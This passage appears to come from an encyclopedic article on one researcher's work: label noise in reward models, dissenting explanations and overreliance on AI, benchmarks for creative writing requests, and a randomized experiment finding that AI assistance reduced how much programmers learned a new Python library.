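Random swaps are also the least harmful kind of labeling error. If labelers share a bias, for example if they favor longer answers, their errors can be concentrated in one kind of pair. Once more than half the labels for that kind are wrong, the model learns the wrong preference. The 2019 study suggests that labelers may make the same errors, at least when they see examples in the same order.

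Noise improved one result, calibration error, which is the typical gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. It fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on UltraFeedback with 30% of labels swapped. This suggests that the original model was overconfident, but it doesn't make noise desirable. Shen and colleagues pointed out that a model can get a perfect calibration score by always predicting the average, which here means giving every answer a 50% chance.

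The third measure was the least predictive. The authors expected training on pairs of very different answers to improve a model more than training on similar ones. This was often true for the smallest model, but such pairs made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. One possible reason is that the similarity scores came from a very small language model and may not be relevant to larger ones.

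Of the three measures, testing how much accuracy a small sample already achieves seems the most useful, because it can save a developer from paying for redundant labels. However, the study did not use its reward models to train chatbots. That training depends on the size of the reward models' scores as well as their order, so noise that barely affects accuracy might still affect the chatbot.

### Overreliance on model predictions

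Even a model trained on good data makes some wrong predictions, and the people who use it may accept them. Overreliance is the share of a model's wrong predictions that people accept. Explaining a wrong prediction can make it more persuasive. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested whether also showing people an opposing argument reduces overreliance. The three authors contributed equally and are listed alphabetically.

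The task was to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. A simple model classified about 87% of the reviews correctly, while people in an earlier study managed at most 62%. The opposing arguments came from a second model, which was 79% accurate. The two models disagreed on 10% of the reviews, and the study used 20 of those. The first model was wrong on eight of them and the second on the other twelve.

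In a preregistered experiment, 178 people judged all 20 reviews with help from the first model. The authors assigned them at random to four groups, which saw:

- only the prediction;
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted;
- the same, plus the second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words;
- the prediction, with the first model's evidence for both sides.

People who saw the second model's dissenting explanation accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw a single supporting explanation (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than those who saw both sides from one model (p = 0.009), so extra information alone doesn't account for the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment also did not confirm the paper's other hypothesis, that people would accept more wrong predictions with a single explanation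 than with none.

Dissent seems to have made people rely less on the model in general, without making them better at spotting its errors. Someone who rejects two more of the eight wrong predictions but gets no more reviews right overall must also make two more mistakes on the other twelve. A later comparison group of 45 people with no AI help suggests the same conclusion. Their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 0.115. Agreement was close to that level among people who saw dissent, but 0.34 among those who saw a single explanation.

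Ignoring the model did not make people less accurate here, because it was right on only 60% of the chosen reviews and unaided people were right on 61%. On ordinary reviews, where the model was far better than people, the same distrust could lower their accuracy. Reingold and colleagues acknowledged that the reviews were unusually hard and that one task could not show whether dissent works in general.

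They also found ways to produce more dissent. Giving extra weight to the first model's mistakes while training the second raised disagreement from about 9% to 15% but lowered the second model's accuracy from 86% to 83%. Another method retrained a model on a single review until it changed its answer, which took at most 20 steps for nearly four fifths of the reviews. But if almost any prediction can get an opposing argument, having one no longer suggests that the prediction is doubtful, so dissent between independently trained models is more informative.

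### What people ask chatbots for

In *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, Shen and Guestrin (2025) used records of AI use to argue that the standard tests of language models missed much of what people wanted. Such records can help show whether people use AI for a given task, which the experiment on dissent and hotel reviews could not. The preprint lists Shen as the first of two authors, while the conference proceedings list only Shen.

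They define creative composition as producing something new within given constraints, where no single answer is correct. It includes stories, poems, cover letters, condolence messages and product names. They started with two public collections of a million conversations each, from 2023 and 2024. After removing duplicates and prompts that were toxic, very short or not in English, they grouped the rest by topic and kept 43 groups with many creative requests, about 289,000 prompts. They then read 100 prompts from each group, 4,300 in total, and had a language model summarize them as a check.

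They sorted the requests into ten themes. Existing benchmarks mostly covered fiction, often at a professional level, and the authors found none for common requests such as cover letters, business proposals or product names. Standard scoring methods compare an answer with a reference, so they wouldn't easily extend to these tasks. The authors proposed judging answers in batches, because a slogan can look original on its own even when ten other models produce the same one. They also wanted tests for stereotypes, false claims and flattery, as well as quality.

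Shen and Guestrin argued that a few heavy users would dominate the rankings on sites where users vote between two models' answers. They were responding to the objection that these sites already cover creative requests. One user's fan fiction prompts outnumbered all the prompts that mentioned a résumé, and one group had 14,006 requests for articles about chemicals.

The same problem makes it hard to say how common creative requests are. Earlier reports put them at 28% to 62% of use, but they used different categories. For one of the two collections, its creators reported 62% and a later analysis reported almost 30%. The paper therefore gives good evidence that people make these requests, weaker evidence of how often, and no evidence of what happened next. A request for a cover letter doesn't show whether the applicant sent it, or whether an employer treated it differently from one written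 without AI. The harms the paper describes are plausible reasons to build tests, but measuring them would take controlled comparisons.

Some of those tests have since appeared. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) covers marketing, and *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) tests creativity more broadly. But *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) still describes a mismatch between everyday creative use and benchmarks that focus on accuracy or productivity. It calls for tests of people and models creating together.

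## The Anthropic Fellows program and the experiment on learning to code

In the Anthropic Fellows program, Shen used a randomized experiment with programmers to study what people learn when AI helps them. Shen had previously studied what people ask chatbots for.

Anthropic launched the Fellows program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows would do AI safety research without officially becoming employees, and Anthropic wanted each to finish a paper as first or joint first author. The first cohort started in March 2025. The second had 32 fellows, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). The term has since shrunk to four months, and Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing and a stipend of $3,850 a week (Rumage, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers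 $3,850 a Week*, 2026), which comes to roughly $67,000 over four months. They also get a shared workspace in Berkeley or London, according to the University of Chicago.

Shen's cohort, exact dates and mentor are unconfirmed. The paper came out in January 2026, so at least part of the fellowship took place between March 2025 and that month. According to a footnote, Shen did the work through the program and Tamkin is affiliated with Anthropic, so ITPro was wrong to call them both fellows. Tamkin is the most likely mentor, because Anthropic researchers propose projects and work on them with the fellows, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Shen and Tamkin thank Ethan Perez, Miranda Zhang and Henry Sleight for making the project possible through the program, but that doesn't show that any of the three mentored Shen.

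The footnote also lists an Anthropic email address for Shen, which is weak evidence of a permanent job because the address appears beside the note about the fellowship. More than 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time, but Shen's job since the fellowship is unconfirmed.

### How the experiment worked

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked whether programmers who use AI for an unfamiliar task still learn what they would have learned without it. Their tasks used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Trio is less well known than Python's standard tool for this, and using it requires understanding new concepts as well as fluency in Python.

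The researchers had difficulty keeping the control group from using AI. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of the control group used it anyway. In the second, with 107 people, about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens, and saw no such cheating in two further pilots of 20 people each.

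The researchers found other problems in the recordings. Some people scrolled through the quiz to find answers in the wording of other questions, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. In the last pilot, many people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, and only 60% of the group without AI finished in time, compared with 90% of the AI group. The main study therefore included syntax hints.

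For the main study, Shen and Tamkin paid each participant $150. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio. Fifty-three people finished. Under a preregistered rule, the researchers disqualified one who had left four quiz questions blank, which left 26 in each group.

All participants began with a short Python exercise without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Both groups had instructions and web search. One group also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and said a quiz would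 follow.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants could not use AI. It covered finding errors in code, working out what code does, and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because people can easily fix syntax mistakes with a web search or an AI query.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average than the group without AI (p = 0.010), a gap of 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because the experiment had only 52 people, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 1 to about 7 points.

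Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The 17% figure matches the difference between the averages in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), which are 50% with AI and 67% without. In a chart in the same article, the average without AI is about 65%.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.391). The figures are compatible with AI saving six minutes or adding two, so they don't show that it saved no time. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the averages may understate how much AI helped.

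Scores differed most on debugging questions, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They think people without AI learned by fixing their own mistakes. That group made a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and they could learn about Trio from some of them. If a programmer calls an asynchronous function but forgets "await", for example, the function never runs, and the programmer has to find out why. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary errors separately from AI use. People in the AI group also rated their own learning lower, and one admitted to getting lazy and skimming the introduction to Trio.

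### Six ways of using the assistant

People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin had screen recordings of 25 of them and identified six patterns of use, which cover 24 of the 25.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
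| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

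The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. The researchers randomized only access to the assistant, and each person chose how to use it, so the difference doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. The paper's abstract comes close to that conclusion when it describes three patterns that "preserve learning outcomes". Someone who already half understood asynchronous code could more easily ask a good conceptual question, while someone who was lost might keep pasting in error messages. In that case, weak understanding would cause the pattern of use, rather than the other way round.

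The groups are also tiny. If one person in a group of two scored five more points, the group's average would rise by 9 percentage points. The patterns separate high and low scorers by 36 percentage points. Ranking the AI group's members by score and splitting the list in half would produce a gap of roughly 33, if their scores were spread out about as much as in the whole sample. The larger gap could reflect a very strong link between behavior and learning, but people drew these categories by hand, and the paper doesn't report whether they knew the scores at the time.

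Anthropic says this analysis does not establish a causal link. A better test would assign the kind of help at random. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in high school mathematics that did so. Ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss on exams. So the kind of help can matter, at least in school mathematics, but this doesn't show that programmers who choose to ask for explanations learn more because of it.

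### Criticism of the experiment

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke objected mainly to the finding on speed. Nine people in the AI group retyped the assistant's code, and four more mixed retyping with pasting. Goedecke estimated that, without those who retyped, AI users were 25% faster. Shen and Tamkin also found that the nine who only pasted were the fastest, while those who retyped took about as long as the group without AI.

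The 25% figure compares a selected part of one group with the whole of the other, so selection may bias it. Still, few programmers retype code at work, so the study is poor evidence that AI doesn't save time. This objection doesn't affect the learning result, because people who retyped code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they delegate to AI, but argues that engineers are paid to deliver working software, and that a faster worker may learn more overall by doing more tasks. In Goedecke's example, AI users learn 75% as much per task, which is also about the ratio of the two groups' quiz scores. They would then need to finish a third more tasks to learn as much as people working without AI. At 23 minutes per task instead of 25, they would finish only about 9% more. The argument might work with a larger speedup, provided each new task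 taught something new.

sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* questions whether the quiz measured skill at all, since people took it right after the tasks. The result might have been different a day or a week later. The paper has only a partial answer. People had to find errors in code, which takes more than remembering a definition, and it is hard to see how the AI group would later retain what it had not learned. But the other group might forget its advantage, or the AI group might catch up the first time it had to fix a real bug. Shen and Tamkin accept that skills form over months or years, and they call for longer studies.

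The choice of an unfamiliar library is easier to defend. Nobody had used Trio before, so the scores depended less on earlier experience, and programmers have to learn new libraries on the job. The drawback is weak motivation, because participants got the same fee however much they learned and none of them needed Trio for work. One AI user said the time limit left less time than usual to understand the code. The experiment therefore shows what happened when people hurried through a task they had little reason to care about, conditions that probably match only some of programmers' work.

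The study had too few novices to support sicpers.info's suggestion that they gained speed from AI without learning less. Among people with one to three years of experience, AI users were faster and did not score significantly worse, but there were only four such people, two in each group, so almost no difference in their scores could have been significant.

The post was right that a table of participants' backgrounds contained an error. In the first version, the years-of-experience counts for the AI group added up to 27 people instead of 26. On February 1, 2026, Shen and Tamkin posted a revision that corrected typos in this table and the link to the study's preregistration. The abstract did not change. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* is in the 2026 program of ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

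Goedecke also wondered why the study used GPT-4o when better models were available. A better model would have made little difference to the code, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks. The bigger change since then is the spread of coding agents, which edit a programmer's files directly. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because their users don't have to work out what to ask at each step.

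### Evidence from other studies in 2026

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested something close to that prediction. 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only general syntax, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent made students more productive, but they understood their code less well. Both groups then had to extend their programs without the agent, and they did so about equally accurately. Agent users started from better code, which made up for understanding it less. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the chatbot users also learned less than they would have alone.

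A larger trial at the Technical University of Munich found no harm to learning, according to a summary in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 452 introductory programming students to do a 90-minute Java exercise with an AI tutor, with unrestricted ChatGPT or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, their gains were within 0.07 standard deviations of the control group's.

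Even the low end of the confidence interval for the Trio result, about 0.18, is larger than that. Students on a course may have had more reason to learn than paid participants in a hurry. The Trio study may also have overestimated the effect, as small studies that find a significant effect often do. In the Munich study, the researchers excluded 177 of the 452 students from the analysis, which could have made the groups less comparable.

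Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The data do not record who used AI, so Yao inferred it from practice habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after an error. The Trio experiment gives this measure some support, since AI users there also ran into fewer errors.

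Yao separated users who had reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI from those who had not. Among non-finalists, a one-standard-deviation increase in signs of AI use was associated with about 18 fewer points of rating gain, about 6% of the average gain. Among finalists, the association was smaller and not significant. For finalists in the university contest who had started competing since AI coding tools arrived, a larger shift toward AI-like practice was associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055). Yao interprets this to mean that people who use AI to support their practice get through the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, while those who use it to replace practice do not.

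This fits the patterns Shen and Tamkin found, but it is weaker evidence of causation than either trial. People also need fewer attempts as they get better at programming, and the change in habits did not closely coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some of the ratings may reflect AI help.

Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that suggests why averages can mislead. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than the control group in a later task without it, but more of them did either well or badly.

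### Human skill and the supervision of AI

Shen and Tamkin are mainly concerned that people need these skills to supervise AI. As AI writes more of the code, programmers shift from writing it to checking it. To check it, they must be able to read code and find errors, which programmers have usually learned by writing and fixing code. If AI does that work while they are learning, they may never gain this ability, and then they will miss mistakes in the code they are responsible for. Shen and Tamkin add that supervision gets harder as AI systems become more capable, so people would be losing skill when they need it more. They consider the risk greatest in high-stakes software, where people may be the last check before release.

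The experiment supports the argument's claim that AI help can reduce what people learn from a task. It did not test the next step, because no participant had to catch an AI's mistake. Debugging questions are a reasonable substitute, but a more direct test would train people on a library with or without AI, then give both groups faulty AI-written code and count the faults they found. Shen's earlier study of dissenting explanations suggests that testing this directly could matter, since its participants accepted fewer wrong predictions without becoming more accurate overall.

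It is also uncertain how much future supervision will involve reading code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 AI agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy relative to technical expertise.

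That makes the ability to check every line less useful, but someone still has to decide which outputs to inspect and recognize a fault when a monitoring tool flags one. Managers' preferences don't show that people can do this well without technical knowledge. The company has also been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, so fewer people there may get to learn these skills on the job, with or without AI.
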